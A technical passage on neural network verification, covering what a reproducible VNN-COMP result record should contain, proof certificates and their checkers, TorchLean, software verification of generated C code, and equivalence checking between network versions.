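Vibecheck's result on ACAS Xu instance 53 shows what a complete record needs. Vibecheck was one of nine tools that proved this instance in 2026, and it took 4.31 seconds. The instances are numbered from 0 and appear to cover property 1 on all 45 networks before property 2. If so, instance 53 tests property 2 on the ninth network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

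| Item | Entry | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | unsat | Competition report |
| Network file | SHA-256 hash of the ONNX file | Compute from the benchmark repository |
| Property file | SHA-256 hash of the VNN-LIB file | Compute from the benchmark repository |
| Opset | Number declared in the network file | Network file |
| Exporter | Name and version of the tool that converted the original .nnet file | Network file, if the tool recorded it |
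| Optimiser | Name, version and passes, or "none" | Benchmark's makers |
| VNN-LIB version | 1.0 or 2.0; the benchmark has both | Log of the run |
| Number type | Type declared in the property file, and the precision Vibecheck computed in | Property file; Vibecheck's settings |
| Tool | Vibecheck, commit 341c56bd5ca719d0935b9b6659c8610158974197 | Competition report |
| Libraries | Versions of Python, Gurobi and the GPU software | Installation script or log |
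| Settings | Full configuration, including the random seed | Vibecheck's repository or log |
| Hardware | Amazon g5.8xlarge: 32 virtual CPUs, 128 GB of memory, A10G GPU with 24 GB | Competition report |
| Driver | Version of the graphics driver | Log of the run |
| Timeout | 116 seconds, plus 1.7 seconds for start-up | Competition report |

A SHA-256 hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file. Two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes, but networks that compute the same function may have different hashes, because renaming a single node changes the hash. The hash is still worth recording because it would have shown whether the Dist Shift files changed.

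The competition report lists the verdict, tool, hardware and timeout. Someone can reconstruct several of the other entries from public files, but only if those files stay available and the logs include the library versions. A script can easily save the remaining items, along with the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions that Roy and colleagues want people to record. For a sat verdict, the record should also include the counterexample, with every input written in enough digits to recover its exact value.

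A repeat with a second tool keeps the two files and changes the entries for the tool, its libraries and its settings. A repeat on a new export keeps the tool and changes the entries for the network file, exporter, optimiser and possibly opset. Changing both the tool and the export at once is a stronger test if the verdicts agree, but it makes a disagreement much harder to explain.

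## Tying a proof to the program that runs

A verdict that other people can reproduce from a good record can still be wrong, or it can be right about a different network from the one in use. Researchers have developed four ways to connect a proof more firmly to the program, and each addresses a different problem.

| Approach | Gap it closes | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates that a small program checks | Errors in the verifier | The checker, the exported file, and the effect of rounding in deployment |
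| One formal meaning for running and proving | Differences between the graph that runs and the graph in the proof | Fast code outside the formal system |
| Verification of the C program | Rounding and order of operations | The software verifier, the compiler and the processor |
| Equivalence checking | Changes between two versions of a network | The equivalence checker and the proof for the first version |

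### What a certificate contains

In proof production, the verifier writes its reasoning to a file, called a certificate, and a much smaller program checks it. Users then don't have to trust the verifier's search or its GPU code, because if a mistake led to a false proof, the certificate would fail the check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proof production to Marabou. Marabou's certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, and each leaf holds the numbers that rule out a counterexample in that branch.

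For the small network from the first section and the property y ≥ 0, the tree needs two leaves, one for z₂ ≥ 0 and one for z₂ ≤ 0. In the first branch the second neuron is linear, so a counterexample would have to satisfy the five equations below with both inputs between 0 and 1 and y negative. The certificate for this branch is the column of multipliers.

| Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| z₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0 | 1 |
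| z₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0 | −1 |
| y − h₁ + h₂ − 0.25 = 0 | 1 |
| h₁ − z₁ = 0 | 1 |
| h₂ − z₂ = 0 | −1 |

The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results. Almost everything cancels, leaving

y − 2x₂ − 0.25 = 0.

If y is negative and x₂ is at least 0, the left side is below −0.25, so it can't equal 0 and the branch contains no counterexample. In the other branch, h₂ = 0 replaces the last equation. The multipliers 1, 0, 1, 1 and −1 then give y − x₁ − x₂ − 0.25 = 0, which is impossible for the same reason.

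Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the equations and limits in a branch conflict. It doesn't matter how the verifier found them because, as with PyRAT's multipliers, a bad choice may fail to prove anything but can't prove something false as long as the checker adds correctly.

The step h₁ = z₁ relies on z₁ never being negative, so it needs its own justification. Isac and colleagues store deductions about a ReLU as lemmas. Each lemma contains the multipliers that prove its starting limit and the name of the rule it applies, which comes from a fixed list built into the checker. A verifier may also tighten ordinary limits thousands of times in one run. To keep the certificate short, Marabou stores one set of multipliers for each current limit, which the checker can use to derive that limit directly from the limits at the start of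 the branch.

Besides verifying each leaf, the checker has to confirm that the tree starts from the right query and that every split covers both cases. It needs only addition, multiplication and comparison, so one leaf is easy to check, but there may be a great many. Isac and colleagues point out that a method for writing a reasonably short certificate for every true property would settle a major open problem by proving that NP equals coNP.

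### Certificates in practice

Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries, and it returned unsat for 113. The certificates for those 113 queries had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves, spread over 16 queries. The researchers then passed the 77 to cvc5, a solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one as unsat in under 20 seconds. Marabou's unsat results were therefore correct, but some of its proof steps were wrong, probably because of rounding.

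Isac and colleagues found that writing proof certificates in Marabou added 5.7% to the running time on average, and that checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. But they had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Preprocessing stayed on but ran before the certificate began, so an error at that stage would have gone unnoticed.

The checker can also make rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that computes in floating point. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). They proved Farkas' lemma in Imandra and used it to show that their checker accepts only valid certificates.

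Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, use a simpler certificate that more verifiers can produce. It lists the branches and leaves out the multipliers. For the small network, the central part would be

```
(assert (or
  (and (<  N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_2 0))))
```

where N_2 is the second hidden neuron. The weights stay in the ONNX file. For each branch, the checker builds the integer program that Tjeng and colleagues introduced, fixes the neurons that the branch mentions, and asks Gurobi whether any solution remains.

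The checker in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 each for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. That count excludes the Gurobi solver, which the paper assumes is correct. This is a large assumption because the branches in NeuralSAT's certificates still had an average of 601 undecided neurons, which leaves much of the reasoning to Gurobi. Gurobi is also a suspected cause of Marabou's false proofs for vision transformers. The paper suggests using several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them.

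The test set had 400 true robustness properties of 16 networks, with 64 to 3,920 neurons each. Within 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 problems, while Marabou and its checker completed 70. Most of this difference may come from the verifiers, because NeuralSAT alone was much faster than Marabou. Duong and colleagues also ran both checkers on the 54 problems that Marabou had verified, which is a better comparison. The slowest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 seconds with Marabou's.

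Certificates were usually small. With the best settings, the median certificate had 36 branches for NeuralSAT and 180 for α,β-CROWN, although the largest trees in the study had more than 10,000. The checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the certificates, depending on the verifier and its settings. It doesn't yet support residual networks. The format also records only splits on neurons, so it can't represent proofs that split the input region, such as JET's.

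Other work tries to make certificates smaller or unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that aren't used to reach the final contradiction, which shrinks certificates by 37% to 82%. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) checks a verifier's bound rules once instead of checking each result. It represents the neurons and connections of an arbitrary network by symbols and proves that the computed bounds always contain the true values. This kind of check could have exposed the wrong rule for average pooling in auto_LiRPA, but it would not show that a particular program follows the rule when it rounds.

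None of these certificates covers rounding in the deployed network. For the earlier version of the small network with an extra neuron, a checker that uses exact arithmetic would accept a certificate for y ≥ 0, even though the binary32 program that adds from left to right violates the property.

### One graph for running and proving

George and colleagues' TorchLean removes the separate export step. Users write a network in a PyTorch-like style inside Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every proof. TorchLean turns the network into a graph of formally defined operators and uses that same graph to run the network, compute gradients and prove properties.

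The definitions do not fix the type of number. For example, each output of a linear layer is b + Σⱼ Wⱼxⱼ, where the values can be real numbers, binary32 numbers or intervals. Each choice gives a different function, so a theorem has to specify which one it is about. A proof that y ≥ 0 for the real-valued version of the network with the extra neuron does not establish the same result for the binary32 version.

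| Reading of the graph | Use | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Stating and proving theorems | Lean itself is correct |
| Intervals and linear bounds | Bounding outputs over a region | Unproved bound rules, where there are any, are correct |
| Binary32 model written in Lean | Reproducing rounding bit by bit | The hardware follows the model |
| Lean's built-in binary32 | Faster runs | Lean's runtime is correct |
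| CUDA code | Runs on a GPU | The GPU code agrees with the graph |

The bit-level binary32 model includes infinities, signed zeros and "not a number" results. George and colleagues also prove that its basic operations agree with a simpler model, which calculates exactly and then rounds, unless one of these exceptional results or an overflow occurs. A user can therefore work out an error bound in the simpler model and apply it to the bit-level one.

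The proof does not cover the GPU computation, because TorchLean's CUDA path calls NVIDIA's libraries and its own kernels, which Lean cannot inspect. George and colleagues specify what each kernel should compute and under which conditions, including the memory layout, the rounding mode and the order of additions. If they have only tested, and not proved, that a kernel agrees with its definition, they record the agreement as an assumption. They acknowledge that some kernels may add numbers in an order that varies between runs, as the GPU measurements described earlier also showed.

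For verification, TorchLean can compute bounds itself or check bounds from an outside tool. The table shows results on 30 instances from the MNIST_FC benchmark.

| Method | Where it ran | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with tuned slopes | Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | Outside tool, CPU | 13 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | Outside tool, GPU | 13 | 7.67 s |

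The GPU tool's results count as TorchLean proofs only after the Lean checker has replayed the tool's bounds. George and colleagues call the first three rows "Lean-verified", but the six proofs still depend on trusting a Python script and Lean's fast built-in floating-point arithmetic. The script converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and Lean then computes the bounds in arithmetic that its core program cannot reason about.

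A second test used a linear classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in any input. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. This network has no hidden layer, so it is far easier to verify than the ones in the competition.

The exact binary32 model is very slow. In one stage of an experiment with a neural controller, a search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds under the model, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean also doesn't yet have a full version of α,β-CROWN's branch and bound. For now, TorchLean is much more useful for making the assumptions behind a result explicit than for proving hard properties of large networks.

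### Verifying the C program

A third approach starts from the program. Tools such as onnx2c turn an ONNX file into plain C code, which specifies the number types and the order of the operations. A software verifier, a tool made to find errors in ordinary programs, can then analyse that code with its binary32 arithmetic. For the small network, the task looks roughly like this:

```
float x1 = any_float(), x2 = any_float();
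assume(x1 >= 0 && x1 <= 1 && x2 >= 0 && x2 <= 1);
float h1 = fmaxf(x1 + x2, 0), h2 = fmaxf(x1 - x2, 0);
float y = h1 - h2 + 0.25f;
assert(y >= 0);
```

The verifier has to show that the last line holds for every pair of inputs that satisfies the second. If the code also contained the extra neuron, written as (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, a correct verifier would report the origin as a counterexample. The guarantee extends to the running program if the compiler keeps the order of operations, which compilers don't always do under "fast math" settings.

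Manino and colleagues tested how well this works with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in the other 462. The correct answers are known in advance, in some cases because the researchers tried every possible binary32 input. They ran eight software verifiers with the settings their developers chose for the 2024 software verification competition, and allowed 15 minutes of processor time per case. The table gives the share of cases that the average verifier answered correctly and incorrectly.

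| Category | Cases | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |
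| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the verifiers gave a correct answer in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%. In the rest they ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error, or returned "unknown". The single layers had only 2 to 10 inputs, so even the easiest category was far from practical use. The last two categories come from VNN-COMP, and their networks have a few hundred neurons, which is small by that competition's standards.

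The averages hide large differences between the tools.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Most errors were false alarms, in which a tool reported a violation that can't happen. Only PeSCo produced false proofs, all on SAT ReLU networks. The main weakness was coverage, since the eight tools together gave 255 correct proofs out of a possible 3,600 (450 true properties for each tool).

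ESBMC had the best record among the tools that made no errors, but it solved only 16 of the 108 Lipschitz-bounded cases, and 10 of those 16 were on networks with just four neurons per layer. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC but say they did not change it for the study.

Functions such as exp and tanh cause separate problems, because the C standard leaves their exact results to the library. In 180 of the programs, the researchers added the source code of these functions from MUSL, a C library. This removed nearly all the incorrect answers from CBMC and Pinaka and hardly changed their number of correct ones. With the same change, CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more cases but got most of them wrong.

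Progress has been uneven. On the same benchmark, ESBMC's incorrect answers fell from 295 to none in 2024, after an earlier version of NeuroCodeBench exposed a bug in the tool. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 cases with 10 errors, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

### Replaying counterexamples in C

Manino and colleagues used two benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2022 to compare verdicts over the reals with the behaviour of a program. They translated the networks into C with onnx2c and ran the competition's counterexamples on the result. Of 208 properties with counterexamples, 206 were still violated in C. For the other two, one about a ground robot and one about an oscillator, none of the eleven submitted counterexamples violated the property in C. Their outputs probably lie so close to the limit that rounding determines the result, as it did for the borderline counterexamples in later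 competitions.

A survival rate of 99% is reassuring for sat verdicts on these small networks, but the test could not cover the 125 properties that the competition's tools had proved. Manino and colleagues had to assume that these properties also hold for the C programs. If the assumption is wrong for any of them, a software verifier that found the violation would be marked as incorrect. No tool has been marked as incorrect in either category so far, but the tools solved very few of these cases.

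### Comparing two versions of a network

If a proof already exists for one version of a network, showing that a second version behaves almost the same may be easier than verifying it from scratch. This is useful after a network is pruned, retrained or quantised, or its graph is rewritten. Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in the set, and Top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class. If each class score differs by less than ε, a robustness proof for the first network with a margin of at least 2ε also holds for the second.

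VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues present, tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer. Suppose the first network's values at some layer are a and the second's are b, and write d = a − b. If the next layers compute Wa + p and W′b + p′, their difference is

Wd + (W − W′)b + (p − p′).

The first term carries the earlier difference forward, and the other two add the effect of the changed weights and biases. At the input, d is 0 because both networks receive the same values. A ReLU can shrink the difference between two numbers but never increase it.

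For example, on the three-digit machine from the section on operator fusion, fusion turned a weight of 1.002 into 1.00. For an input x between 0 and 1, the two results differ by 0.002x, which is at most 0.002. After a ReLU and a layer with weight 5, the difference is at most 0.01. A property that the original satisfies with a margin of more than 0.01 therefore also holds for the fused network over the reals. As with the quantised neuron, bounding the two outputs separately would give a much looser bound on the difference, about 5.

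VeryDiff represents both networks' values and their difference as zonotopes, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. For ε-equivalence, its median speedup over earlier tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the ninth.

Tracking the difference between the networks did not help with Top-1 equivalence. Even a small difference can swap two classes with nearly equal scores, so the verifier must still determine how each network ranks the classes. Teuber and colleagues also prove that verifying Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, and so as hard as ordinary verification. They propose a weaker goal, in which the second network must agree only where the first is confident. On this goal, VeryDiff certified 327% more queries than α,β-CROWN. For networks that classify particle jets at CERN, it was more than 300 times faster in the median case.

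VeryDiff compares real-valued networks, so it can detect changes in weights but not in rounding. Proving that two programs agree when rounding is taken into account is much harder. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove that two ways of multiplying matrices were equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

Checking fusion this way is also difficult in practice because VeryDiff moves through both networks in step, so they need the same number of layers, and a fused network has fewer. One could add a layer to the fused network that returns its input unchanged, but someone would have to automate this before it became a routine check on export tools.

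### Proving a rewrite once

Developers can prove that a rewriting rule is correct for every network instead of comparing each new pair of networks. The algebra for folding batch normalisation is such a proof on paper, and TorchLean's theorem about fused attention is a computer-checked one. George and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov on a formally verified converter that imports networks into the theorem prover Coq.

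A verified rule would prevent faults like those Louloudakis and Rajan found in the ONNX Optimizer, provided that the proof covers the code that applies the rule. The proof would have to include both the formula and the conditions for applying it, such as the requirement that no other node reads the value that fusion removes. A proof over the reals would still leave out the rounding of the new weights, which the difference bound above can cover.

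*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part certificate for verifiers that replace a large network with a smaller one. One part is a proof that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other is a proof that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. The work is still in progress, but a front end that simplifies graphs could use the same structure to let users trace the verdict back to the original file.

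### From a certificate to the deployed program

A certificate can also provide a margin for rounding error. In both branches of the small network's certificate, y has a multiplier of 1 and the constant is −0.25, so the same numbers that prove y ≥ 0 also prove y ≥ 0.25. In binary32, rounding changes this network's output by less than 10⁻⁶. This is smaller than the 0.25 margin, so y ≥ 0 also holds for the deployed program. A user has to trust only the arithmetic in the checker and in the error bound.

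The same calculation correctly fails for the version with the extra neuron, whose rounding bound exceeds the margin. Murray's certifier already combines a margin with a rounding bound in this way for Lipschitz-based proofs. Extending the method to branch-and-bound certificates would protect a complete verifier's results in the same way, as long as the deployed library computes ordinary sums in the stated format.
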